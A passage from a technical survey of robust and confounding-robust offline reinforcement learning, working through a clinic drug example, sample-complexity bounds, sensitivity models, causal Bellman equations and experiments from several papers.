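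1. Estimate the transition model from the log by maximum likelihood. With finitely many states, this gives the observed frequencies.
2. Form a confidence region of all models that are close to the estimate, on average over the logged state-action pairs. The region shrinks as the log grows, and with high probability it contains the old environment.
3. Around each model P in the region, put a set Φ(P) of environments that P might turn into. The analyst specifies these sets in advance.
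4. Score each policy by its lowest expected return over all of these changed environments, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The score is therefore one worst case inside another:

score(π) = min over P in the region of [ min over P̃ in Φ(P) of J(π; P̃) ]

where J(π; P̃) is the expected return of π in environment P̃. With 1,000 trials of the risky action, the confidence region extends down to a success rate of 0.861. A possible fall of 0.1 lowers this to 0.761, so the algorithm picks the risky action. For a single success rate, the two radii simply add up.

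The guarantee follows from the same argument as for ordinary pessimism, but it concerns a policy's robust value, meaning its worst expected return over the changes that could really happen. With n logged trajectories, the gap between the chosen policy's robust value and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in all the problems that Blanchet and colleagues analyze, including some with infinitely many states.

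The guarantee compares the chosen policy only with the best robust policy. If the risky action's reward could fall by 0.25, the algorithm picks the safe action even with unlimited data. It then earns 0.7 instead of 0.9 if the environment hasn't changed.

### Coverage of environments that nobody has seen

The log comes from the old environment, but a policy's score depends on what it would do in changed ones. Blanchet and colleagues therefore require *robust partial coverage*, which means that the log must cover the states and actions the best robust policy would visit in every environment in the set around the old one. To measure coverage, they compare how often that policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the log. They average the square of this ratio over the log and take the largest average across all time steps and environments in the set. The log doesn't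 have to cover other policies, whereas earlier work by Zhou and colleagues (2021) required data on every state-action pair.

A change in the environment can worsen coverage even if the policy stays the same. In the clinic, the policy of treating only severe patients had a concentrability coefficient of 1.3. Suppose a new strain lowers every patient's chance of mild illness next month by 0.25. The long-run share of severe patients under this policy rises from 29% to 64%. Treated severe patients make up 22.5% of the log, so the coefficient rises to 2.9. By the earlier error bounds, evaluating the policy to the same accuracy would take more than twice as much data.

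The choice of distance also affects what the log must contain. With a total variation set, the opponent can move some probability to any state, so the log has to include the best robust policy's action in every state. With a relative-entropy set, the opponent can only reweight transitions that were already possible, for example by making a rare complication common. Relative-entropy sets therefore require less coverage from the log, but they don't protect against new kinds of events.

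### What robustness costs in data

*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) studies problems with finitely many states and relative-entropy sets of a fixed radius σ. For the risky action, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 corresponds to σ = 0.044, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.65 corresponds to σ = 0.227. The safe action becomes better at about σ = 0.154.

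Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, applies the robust Bellman operator with radius σ to the estimated model and then subtracts a penalty for sampling error. For a state-action pair with N records, the penalty is proportional to

1/(σ(1 − γ)) · √(1/(P̂_min · N))

apart from logarithms and smaller terms, where P̂_min is the smallest positive transition probability estimated for that pair. Rare transitions matter because the opponent can make them common. In 20 trials of the risky action, for example, there is a 12% chance of seeing no failures, which would leave the opponent nothing to reweight. The guarantee for DRVI-LCB accordingly requires a minimum log size, which grows as the rarest logged pair and the rarest transition become rarer.

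The table compares the number of transitions needed to get within ε of the best value, or the best robust value for robust learning, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming ε is small. P_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. C is the single-policy coverage coefficient, and in the robust case it is the largest such coefficient over the uncertainty set. In both cases, visit frequencies are capped at 1/S when computing C.

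| Problem | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary offline learning, best known algorithm | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Robust learning with DRVI-LCB | SC/(P_min(1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²) |
| Lower limit for robust learning, σ up to about 1 − γ | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Lower limit for robust learning, σ close to log(1/P_min) | SC/(P_min(1 − γ)²σ²ε²) |

With γ = 0.9, P_min = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the bound for DRVI-LCB is 10,000 times the ordinary one, even for the same C. Much of this gap probably comes from the analysis, because the bound goes to infinity as σ approaches zero, even though the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou (2023) removed the dependence on σ for small radii, but their bound depends more strongly on rare transitions and their method needs a simulator.

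For large radii, some of the extra data is unavoidable. When σ is close to log(1/P_min), the opponent can make the rarest outcome almost certain. The lower limit on the number of samples then exceeds what ordinary learning needs by a factor of (1 − γ)/(P_minσ²), which grows without bound as the rarest transition becomes rarer. DRVI-LCB is within a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² of this limit. Shi and Chi leave the lower limit for intermediate radii open.

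### A gambler with a changed coin

Shi and Chi tested their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, on a game in which a gambler bets on up to 100 coin flips and wins by reaching a balance of 50. In the data, the coin came up heads 60% of the time. They compared DRVI-LCB with the same robust method without the sampling penalty, using σ = 0.1 and between 100 and 5,000 samples for each state, action and time step. Over ten repetitions, DRVI-LCB came closer to the best robust value, especially with few samples. The result was similar when the data were trajectories from a policy that bet at random.

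Next they trained DRVI-LCB on 1,000 samples per state, action and step, with radii of 0.01 and 0.2, which let the chance of heads fall from 60% to about 53% and 29% respectively. They then changed the coin and played 3,000 games at each of several chances of heads between 25% and 75%. For comparison, they used the best non-robust policy for the original coin, computed from the exact model. This policy won most often when the coin was close to the original, but the robust policies won much more often once the chance of heads fell below about 50%.

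In the experiment, robustness clearly helped when the environment changed in the expected way. But the experiment varied a single coin bias shared by all balances, while the algorithm's rectangular uncertainty set allows a different bias at each balance. A set that required the same bias at every balance would have led to a less cautious policy.

### Long-run average reward

Discounted bounds become useless as γ approaches 1, because they contain powers of 1/(1 − γ). Problems without a natural end, such as managing a chronic illness, are often better described by the average reward per step. Bounds for this case can replace 1/(1 − γ) with the *bias span*, the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states. If the clinic treats everyone, and the drug works as it did in the log, a patient who starts mild can expect 0.67 more mild months in total than one who starts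 severe, so the span is 0.67.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that about

SA · Span²/(p² · ε²)

samples are enough to learn a policy within ε of the best robust average reward, where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the original environment. Estimating that best average without finding a policy takes fewer samples, with p in place of p². The algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1 and doesn't need to know the span in advance.

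Earlier bounds, such as one by Xu and colleagues (2025), required the process to be able to reach every state from every other without falling into a fixed cycle. Lu and colleagues allow states that every policy eventually leaves for good, and require only that some policy connects each pair of the remaining states. For relative-entropy sets, they also limit the radius so that the opponent can't eliminate a transition and cut states off from one another. For total variation sets, any positive radius works, because the opponent can move the process between any two states.

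Robustness can require far fewer extra samples than the discounted bounds suggest. For total variation sets of radius δ, Lu and colleagues cite a bound by Yang and colleagues (2026) of SA(Span + δ · Span²)/ε², which doesn't depend on how rare the transitions are but requires a stronger condition on how the states connect. Compared with δ = 0, robustness multiplies the number of samples by 1 + δ · Span, which is 1.5 for a radius of 0.1 and a span of 5.

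These average-reward results all assume a simulator of the original environment that can produce samples for any state and action. With a fixed dataset, the analysis would also have to account for gaps in coverage.

### Who chooses the radius?

None of these methods uses the logged data to estimate how large a change to expect. Blanchet and colleagues give the learner the set of possible changes as an input. Shi and Chi also fix the radius of this set in advance, and they write that tuning the radius and choosing the distance measure would require a different framework.

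We can't tell from a single log of the old environment how much the environment will change. Suppose the risky action's success rate will either stay at 0.9 or fall to 0.65 after data collection. The log has the same distribution in both cases, so even unlimited data can't distinguish them. Holding back part of the log for validation doesn't help, because that part also comes from the old environment. Data from several hospitals or years would provide some evidence about how much environments vary, which can be used to build the uncertainty set.

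The worst-case criterion is also a choice. If the rate could fall by as much as 0.25, the safe action is best by this criterion, but it yields 0.2 less than the risky one if nothing changes. The risky action yields only 0.05 less than the safe one if the rate falls all the way to 0.65. Someone who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose the risky action.

An analyst who can't justify a particular radius can still report the radius at which the decision changes. Here the risky action is better as long as its success rate falls by less than 0.2. A doctor may be able to judge whether a fall of that size is plausible even if they can't estimate the largest possible fall.

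### Adapting after deployment

A policy that acts many times can detect that the environment has changed. Suppose the risky action's success rate is equally likely to have stayed at 0.9 or fallen to 0.3, and the policy has 100 decisions to make.

| Policy | Total reward if the rate is 0.9 | Total reward if the rate is 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Always risky | 90 | 30 | 60 |
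| Risky ten times, then continue only if at least seven succeeded | 89.8 | 65.6 | 77.7 |

The adaptive policy has the best average by a wide margin. Under the worst-case criterion, taking the safe action every time would still be better, because 70 is more than 65.6. The two approaches therefore differ in their objective as well as in whether the policy has a memory. Adapting would have no benefit if there were only one decision.

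Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) develop this approach for gaps in the data in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. A log is usually consistent with many environments. They start from a prior over environments, use the log to compute how probable each one is, and look for the policy with the highest return averaged over these probabilities. The policy doesn't know which environment it is in, but each transition it observes provides evidence. They prove that the best policy generally depends on the history as well as the current state, and that in some problems every policy without memory does far worse.

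Their argument assumes that the log came from the environment in which the policy will act. If the environment has changed, the same method can adapt very slowly. Suppose the log contains 10,000 trials of the risky action with 9,000 successes, and the prior treats the success rate as constant. After 100 more trials with only 30 successes, the estimated rate is still 89%, so the policy keeps taking the risk. To respond sooner, it needs a prior that allows for changes, but the log can't determine that prior, just as it can't determine a radius. Experience after deployment can still correct a poor prior if the prior gives the true change some probability, whereas the radius used for a fixed policy stays the same.

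Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, trains several Q-functions on the log to represent different possible environments, rather than modeling those environments directly. It also trains a policy whose inputs are the current state and a weight for each Q-function. The weights start equal. After each step, the algorithm lowers the weights of the Q-functions with large Bellman errors on the new transition, and the policy then favors actions that the other Q-functions rate highly.

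In one test, an agent had to leave a room with four doors, and a photograph indicated which one was unlocked. A policy without memory that misclassifies the photograph can keep trying the same locked door for the whole episode. APE-V had the highest success rate, and it often succeeded even when only one of its Q-functions had classified the photograph correctly.

A second test used mazes that were not in the training data. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic method using the same kind of ensemble. With 1,000, the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the four-point uncertainty reported for each. On simulated robots from a standard benchmark, APE-V scored between 0.7 and 4.2 points higher than a leading pessimistic method on four of five datasets and 3.3 points lower on the fifth. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement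 on this benchmark relatively minor and suggest that its datasets rarely allow a choice between several distinct strategies.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adaptation should be a general goal whenever a policy will keep learning in use, whether it must adapt to changes in the environment or to gaps in the data. Their main objection to strong pessimism is that it can give promising actions almost no probability, so the policy is unlikely to discover later that they are good. They accept that pessimism is important for preventing inflated value estimates and that some of it may still be necessary, but they cite recent work in which planning over long horizons also controlled such errors.

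How convincing this is depends on the application. A driver who tries an unfamiliar side street can turn back, but a patient may not recover from the wrong drug. Adaptation also requires feedback that arrives soon enough to affect later decisions. If a treatment's effect takes five years to appear, a policy could harm many patients before there was any evidence of a change. Ni and colleagues reply that an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse. But there is little theory for such policies. Ni and colleagues say that proving guarantees for policies that discover good actions during deployment is a largely open problem, and they also ask how guarantees should change when the environment does.

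The experiments described here don't compare the two approaches directly. Shi and Chi changed the coin but tested only policies that couldn't learn from the flips, while Ghosh and colleagues tested adaptation without deliberately changing the dynamics. Ni and colleagues propose a benchmark that could do both. It would test policies in the original and changed environments, and give them more information about the change in some tests than in others. Each policy would play several episodes in the same environment and keep its memory between them. Its score would be the total return over all the episodes, so any reward lost during early experiments would count against the reward gained from what it learned.

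## What if the logged actions depended on something that was not recorded?

When the environment changes, an accurate log goes out of date. A hidden confounder makes a log misleading from the start.

If nobody had recorded severity in the clinic's first-visit log, the log would show only that 58% of 500 treated patients and 70% of 500 untreated patients recovered. In fact, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 70%, and treating nobody gives 55%. The 12-point difference in the log is about four standard errors. With 100,000 patients it would be about 40, so more data would only make an analyst surer of the wrong conclusion that the drug does harm. Pessimism about sampling error doesn't help either, because its margins shrink as the data grow while the estimates stay wrong.

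No method can recover the true rates from this log alone. But if we assume a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the doctors, we can use the log to narrow each rate to a range. Statisticians call this partial identification, and they call the study of how the range depends on the assumed limit *sensitivity analysis*.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Let b(a | s, u) be the probability that a doctor chooses action a when the recorded state is s and the hidden variable is u. Let b(a | s) be the average of this probability over all patients in state s, which an analyst can estimate from the log. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits the ratio between the two odds:

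1/Γ ≤ [b(a | s, u)/(1 − b(a | s, u))] / [b(a | s)/(1 − b(a | s))] ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, the hidden variable did not influence the doctors. In the clinic they treated half of all patients, so the overall odds of treatment were 1. The odds were 0.8/0.2 = 4 for severe patients and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for mild ones, so 4 is the smallest value of Γ for which the model holds.

An analyst who knew each patient's severity could correct the average for the treated group by giving each patient the weight W = b(a | s)/b(a | s, u). This is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for severe patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for mild ones. In general, the model implies

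α ≤ W ≤ β, where α = b(a | s) + (1 − b(a | s))/Γ and β = b(a | s) + Γ(1 − b(a | s))

and the weights must average 1 within the treated group. Without severity, the analyst doesn't know who should get which weight, but can look for the most extreme assignments that these rules allow.

The recovery rate under treatment is lowest if every treated patient who recovered has the minimum weight of 0.625, which gives 0.58 × 0.625 = 0.3625. The other treated patients then need an average weight of 1.52, which is within the limit of 2.5. The rate is highest if the 42% who did not recover have the minimum weight, which gives 1 − 0.42 × 0.625 = 0.7375. For untreated patients, the same steps give a lowest rate of 0.70 × 0.625 = 0.4375 and a highest rate of 1 − 0.30 × 0.625 = 0.8125.

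| Policy | Rate in the log | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.58 | 0.3625 | 0.7375 | 0.70 |
| Treat nobody | 0.70 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 | 0.55 |

Each range contains the true recovery rate. But a rule that picks the policy with the best worst case withholds the drug, because the worst-case recovery rate is 0.4375 without it and 0.3625 with it. As a result, 15 fewer patients per 100 recover. The guarantee holds, since the true rate without treatment is above 0.4375, but it doesn't imply that the chosen policy is the better one. Minimizing the largest possible regret leads to the same mistake, because withholding the drug could lower the recovery rate by at most 0.30, while prescribing it could lower the rate by up to 0.45.

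The ranges are still useful for judging a conclusion. At Γ = 1, the drug seems harmful according to the log. The two ranges meet at 0.64 when Γ = 1.4, so the log no longer supports that conclusion if the hidden variable could raise or lower the odds of treatment by a factor of more than 1.4. A doctor who knows that colleagues prescribe the drug mainly to severe patients would find an effect that large plausible.

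A third option is to leave the decisions to the doctors. In the log, 640 of the 1,000 patients recovered under this policy, so its value is 0.64 whatever the doctors based their choices on. A worst-case rule that can choose current practice will do so, because 0.64 is above both lower bounds. It then yields six fewer recoveries per 100 patients than treating everyone, rather than 15 fewer. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a related option for cases where the bounds are too wide to justify compulsory assignment. It lets people choose for themselves, because they may know something about themselves that the policymaker doesn't.

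### Where Γ comes from

The log can't determine Γ, for the same reason that it can't determine the drug's effect. Analysts usually calibrate Γ against recorded variables. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a study in which smoking corresponds to a value of 1.5. An analyst who doubts that any unrecorded variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might use 3. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. This calibration assumes that the missing variable resembles the recorded ones. That assumption can fail in the clinic example, where the missing variable is severity, which doctors pay most attention to.

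Jin and colleagues applied worst-case policy learning to two American programs. For job training, the method that ignores hidden confounders produces a policy that recommends training for nearly everyone. As Γ rises, the robust policy becomes more selective and favors people with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool program, the ordinary policy enrolls no children, while the robust policy enrolls those from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers. Accounting for hidden confounders can therefore increase treatment as well as reduce it. Assumptions about confounding affect the recommendations in both programs, but these results don't show that the new policies are better, because the true effect of each policy remains unknown.

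### A hidden variable drawn afresh at every step

Over many steps, the difficulty of the problem depends on whether the hidden variable is affected by the past. Suppose the clinic now records severity, but not the brief monthly infections from the earlier example, which influenced both prescriptions and later illness. This confounder is *memoryless*, because its value this month doesn't depend on earlier states, actions or infections.

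Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that for policies that use only the recorded state, the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities average over the hidden variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · P(s′ | s, a, u)

The frequencies in the log are different:

P_log(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · [b(a | s, u)/b(a | s)] · P(s′ | s, a, u)

If doctors prescribe more often during infections, infected patients are over-represented among the treated, and the factor in brackets measures by how much. This factor is 1/W, so the limits on W keep the ratio P(s′ | s, a)/P_log(s′ | s, a) between α and β for every next state.

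That gives an uncertainty set around the logged distribution for each state-action pair. The sets for different pairs can be chosen separately, so the result is a robust Markov decision process with state-action rectangularity, and the robust Bellman equation applies. Under the stated assumptions, the true transition model provably belongs to the uncertainty set, so in this case the link between causal inference and distributional robustness is formal.

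The worst case in each set also has a simple form. The opponent gives weight β to the worst outcomes and α to the rest, and for the weights to average 1, the worst outcomes must make up a share 1/(1 + Γ) of the total. The lowest possible mean is therefore

α · (mean of all outcomes) + (1 − α) · (mean of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes)

In the first-visit example with Γ = 4, this share is one fifth. More than a fifth of treated patients failed to recover, so the second mean is zero and the formula gives 0.625 × 0.58 = 0.3625, as before.

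When the monthly clinic records severity but not infections, the formula gives the following chances of mild illness next month. The logged chances are the same as in the weighting example.

| Severity and action | Share of such patients who got this action | Chance in the log | Worst case, Γ = 2 | Worst case, Γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Severe, no drug | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
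| Mild, drug | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Mild, no drug | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Hidden selection can matter most for actions that are rare in the log. Doctors gave the drug to only a fifth of mild patients, and that fifth might have been unusual, so the worst case for treating mild patients falls quickly as Γ rises. Treating everyone has the best worst case up to Γ = 3.5. Above that, the robust policy stops treating mild patients. With Γ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the worst-case value of treating everyone falls from 1.75 to 1.56 for a mild patient and from 1.25 to 1.10 for a severe one. As with changes in the environment, these losses don't shrink as the log grows.

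Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a memoryless assumption to bound a policy's long-run average reward. They searched over all ratios of visit frequencies consistent with the log and with Γ. Their bounds are the narrowest possible, but computing them is a difficult non-convex problem. Bruns-Smith and Zhou instead adapt fitted Q-iteration, which estimates a Q-function by repeated regression. Each round first estimates the threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest, then fits the worst-case mean with a correction that makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the threshold. The method also works with large or continuous state spaces.

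### Tighter sets and what they assume

The bounds from the robust Bellman equation are exact with two actions but can be too wide with three or more. For each value of the hidden variable, the probabilities that a doctor chooses each action must add up to one. Picking the worst case for each action separately ignores this constraint and can combine choices that no single behavior policy could have produced.

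*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) enforces the requirement. This links the choices for different actions in the same state, so only state rectangularity remains, but efficient algorithms exist for that case too. The method also assumes that the hidden variable has two values and a known distribution, and it adds a second limit, Δ, on how much this variable can change the odds of each next state. A hidden variable that had no influence on what happens next would cause no bias, even if it strongly influenced the doctors.

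The second limit made a large difference in four small simulated problems where the new policy was better than the behavior policy. With a limit on Γ alone, the lower bound could no longer prove this once Γ reached 6 in one problem and some value below 3 in the other three. When Δ was also limited to 2, the bound still proved it in three of the four problems for every Γ tested, up to 10. The improvement comes from knowledge about how the system works, such as a doctor's judgment that an unrecorded infection can't more than double the odds of a relapse.

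In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem with three or more actions by placing the limit directly on the transitions. They assume that the true probability of each next state differs from the logged one by at most a chosen factor in either direction. Under this assumption, their bounds are exact for any number of actions. They combine the worst-case Q-function with the worst-case visit frequencies, as in double reinforcement learning, so small errors in either have little effect on the result. If some of the estimated components are wrong, the bounds become wider but stay valid.

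Their model treats a hidden confounder and a change in the environment after data collection the same way, because both make the true transitions differ from the logged ones. An analyst concerned about both can use one uncertainty set, but it has to be large enough to cover their combined effect.

### When the hidden variable persists

Most unrecorded variables in medicine persist over time. Bruns-Smith contrasts socioeconomic status, which rarely changes between a patient's visits, with shocks to the oil supply, which a central bank might reasonably treat as independent from one quarter to the next. When the variable persists, the reduction to a robust Markov decision process no longer holds. The patient's history contains information about the hidden variable, so the recorded state alone is not enough to predict the next one. The problem becomes a *partially observed* Markov decision process,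 which is much harder to solve in general. Methods based on the Bellman equation can be biased even in a randomized trial, where nothing confounds the actions. Importance sampling over whole trajectories avoids this bias.

When the unrecorded variable persists, small biases at each step also multiply. Suppose half of all patients are frail, nobody records this, and at every visit doctors treat a frail patient with probability 0.2 and a robust one with probability 0.8. Among patients treated at one visit, robust patients outnumber frail ones by 4 to 1. Among those treated at ten visits in a row, the ratio is 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The log then contains almost no information about how frail patients would do under continuous treatment, although they are half the population. If frailty were redrawn at each visit, the ratio would be 4 to 1 every time.

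*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, by Namkoong and colleagues, deals with persistent variables by assuming that only one decision was confounded. The paper applies its bounds to simulated treatment of sepsis and to interventions for autistic children. Its Γ directly compares the odds for two values of the hidden variable, so it differs from the Γ defined above. In the first-visit example, the odds are 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the paper's Γ would be 16 instead of 4.

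Bruns-Smith compared these bounds with the memoryless bounds on the four simulated problems, with only the first decision confounded. In a grid task where the estimate without confounding was −0.36, the lower bound was −0.41 under the memoryless assumption and −2.39 without it. In another task, the three figures were 0.70, 0.40 and 0.03. Using the same value of Γ for both methods, which favors the wider bounds, improved the wider bounds in two problems but left them unusable in the other two. Bruns-Smith calls them enormously conservative. But they allow for more kinds of confounding, and if the hidden variable persists, the memoryless bounds may not contain the true value.

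It therefore matters which kind of variable is missing. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that under the memoryless assumption, the recorded states and actions form a Markov process, which an analyst can check. If a patient's earlier history helps predict the next state, the assumption is false. Passing the test doesn't rule out confounding, as the hidden infections show, but it makes a strong persistent influence less likely.

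Researchers don't fully agree on which hidden variables count as memoryless. Kallus and Zhou include a fixed trait such as socioeconomic status, while Bruns-Smith uses a fixed trait as the simplest case in which the reduction fails. Kallus and Zhou formally require that switching policies change how often each state occurs by the same factor for every value of the hidden variable. A fixed trait that affects both treatment and recovery will usually violate this. For example, if doctors had rarely treated frail patients, a switch to treating everyone would change how often each state occurs much more for frail patients than for robust ones.

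### The causal Bellman equation

If nobody can defend a value of Γ, it is still possible to compute bounds without one. Suppose we want to know the value of action a in state s. In a share b(a | s) of cases, the person who produced the log chose a, and the log contains what happened. In the remaining cases we know nothing about what a would have led to, except that the reward can't be lower than some minimum r_min and the next state can't be worse than the worst state. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a *causal Bellman equation* for a lower bound L on the best achievable value:

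L(s, a) = b(a | s) · [r̃(s, a) + γ E max L(s′, a′)] + (1 − b(a | s)) · [r_min + γ min max L(s″, a′)]

Here r̃ is the average logged reward, s′ follows the logged transitions, each maximum is over the next action a′, and the minimum is over all states s″. The equation again assumes that the hidden variable is redrawn at each step.

For the first visit with severity hidden, the lower bounds are 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 without it, and the upper bounds are 0.79 and 0.85. The marginal sensitivity model gives the same lower bounds as Γ grows without limit, because α then falls to b(a | s). For a single choice between two actions, such ranges always overlap, so we can never prove from a confounded log which action is better unless we assume something about the hidden variable.

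A policy that maximizes the lower bound favors actions that are common in the log. If c is the value of the second bracket, the bound equals c + b(a | s) · [logged value − c], which multiplies an action's logged advantage over the worst case by how often the log contains that action. To reach the same bound, an action chosen 10% of the time needs nine times the advantage of one chosen 90% of the time. The policy therefore tends to imitate the log, which works well if an expert produced it and poorly if its usual choices were bad.

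### Tests with deep networks

Li and colleagues built the equation into Causal DQN, a version of the deep Q-network. After each logged transition, the algorithm moves the estimate for the chosen action toward the usual target and the estimates for all other actions toward the worst case.

They tested it on twelve Atari games. A skilled program that saw the whole screen supplied the demonstrations, while the learner saw a screen with some areas blacked out. They chose these areas by measuring which parts of the image influenced the demonstrator. In Pong, they hid the opponent's paddle and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the center when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that can't see the opponent would overestimate the value of center shots.

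On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 after a million steps. Three ordinary deep Q-networks averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. Two learned from the same demonstrations, and the third by playing the masked game. Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator had come to rely on irrelevant parts of the screen.

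The difference in scores is very large, but several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about offline learning. The algorithm requested new demonstrations throughout training instead of learning from a fixed log. The network that played the masked games itself began to improve after about three million steps, so the comparison at one million partly measures how quickly each one learns. The main comparison also lacks an algorithm that only imitates the demonstrator, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the way the equation favors the expert's common choices. Finally, the lower bound assumes that the hidden variable doesn't persist, but an opponent's paddle stays close to where it was in the previous frame.

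A second project, *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, presented in 2026), concerns robots that learn from images. It builds on the method in *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025), which is designed for logs that contain several distinct ways of doing a task. In that method, a generative model learns the distribution of logged actions, and a separate, faster policy learns to choose valuable actions while staying close to that model. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim observe that such methods do much worse from images than from exact measurements of the same scene. They attribute this to confounding, because the expert who produced the data acted on exact measurements, while the learner gets only blurry images.

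In continuous problems any exact action has probability zero, so b(a | s) has no direct meaning. The algorithm replaces it with a classifier's estimate D that an action came from the behavior policy and not from the learned one. It also trains several Q-functions and scores each action by

D · (average of the Q-functions) + (1 − D) · (lowest of the Q-functions)

The reported average success rate is 20% higher than with Flow Q-learning. But the lowest of several estimates is not a worst case over hidden confounders. If we trained several models on a large clinic log that omits severity, they would all learn recovery rates close to 58% and 70%, and the lowest estimate would be barely below the average. The formula penalizes unfamiliar actions on which the models disagree, which could raise success rates even if confounding were not the main problem.

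Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use confounded data only to speed up later learning in the environment. They replace the worst case in the causal Bellman equation with the best case, which gives an upper bound φ(s) on the value of each state s. For each transition from s to s′, the learner then receives an extra reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s). Rewards of this form encourage moves toward promising states and leave the optimal policy unchanged even when φ is wrong, though errors in φ may slow learning. The neural-network version relies on several approximations, including Gaussian models of actions and state changes, so φ may not be a true upper bound.

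The researchers created confounding by deleting measurements, such as a joint angle or a velocity, from simulated robot tasks. The log came from controllers that had all the measurements. They tested 18 combinations of task and missing measurements, and compared each result with that of the same learner without the extra reward. The average score was 1.29 times this baseline, compared with 0.85 times when the extra reward came from conservative Q-learning. The median gain was 9%, and more than half of the 29% average gain came from one combination whose results varied widely between runs.

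A learner with a memory had a higher average, 1.93, but a median of only 0.89. When the angle of its front tip was hidden, a simulated cheetah scored about 2,000 with or without the extra reward, and about 8,000 with a memory. Joint angles change gradually, so a network can infer the missing one from recent movements, which it could not do with a variable drawn afresh at every step. The result suggests that inferring some persistent hidden variables from history works better than guarding against them, although the memory-based learner failed in most of the more complex tasks.

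### Delphic uncertainty

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) proposes measuring the uncertainty due to confounding, which it calls *delphic* uncertainty, and accounting for it during learning. This is distinct from the uncertainty due to a finite log.

The clinic's log without severity has at least two explanations. In the first, doctors chose at random, and the recovery rate would be 58% if every patient got the drug and 70% if none did. In the second, doctors mostly treated severe patients, and those rates would be 70% and 55%. Both explanations produce the same log, so logging more patients can't narrow the gaps between them, which are 12 points with the drug and 15 points without it. A learner that accounts for these gaps can be more cautious where the explanations differ and rely on the data where they agree.

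The paper claims to be the first to address this kind of confounding in deep offline reinforcement learning, and reports better policies as a result. The approach doesn't require an analyst to defend a single explanation, but it still needs assumptions. If the analyst considers only explanations in which doctors chose almost at random, those explanations will give nearly the same answer, that the drug is harmful, and the measured uncertainty will be small.

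## Can instruments, proxies or mediators remove hidden confounding?

When severity is missing from the clinic's log, the states, actions and outcomes alone can only give us bounds on the true recovery rates. Some logs also contain variables that let us identify the rates themselves, even though the confounder stays hidden. These may be an *instrument*, which influences the treatment from outside, a *mediator*, through which the treatment works, or a pair of *proxies*, which are imperfect measurements of the confounder.

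In the graphs below, A is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and the hidden confounder U has arrows to both.

| Extra variable | Graph, besides U → A and U → Y | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument Z | Z → A → Y | Z is unrelated to U and affects the outcome only through the treatment |
| Mediator M | A → M → Y | The treatment works only through M, and U does not affect M directly |
| Proxies Z and W | Z ← U → W, A → Y | Given U, the two proxies are unrelated, Z does not affect the outcome and the treatment does not affect W |

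*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) formally defines instruments and proxies and gives the intuition for mediators. All three methods replace the assumption of no hidden confounders with assumptions that certain arrows are absent from the causal graph.

### A coin flip that changes some prescriptions

Suppose the clinic's software tosses a fair coin for each new patient and reminds the doctor about the drug if it lands heads. The reminder raises the probability of treatment from 0.1 to 0.3 for mild patients and from 0.7 to 0.9 for severe ones. Overall, doctors still treat 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones, so a log that omits severity shows the same misleading recovery rates as before, 58% with the drug and 70% without.

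| Coin | Received the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 40% | 62.5% |
| Heads | 60% | 65.5% |

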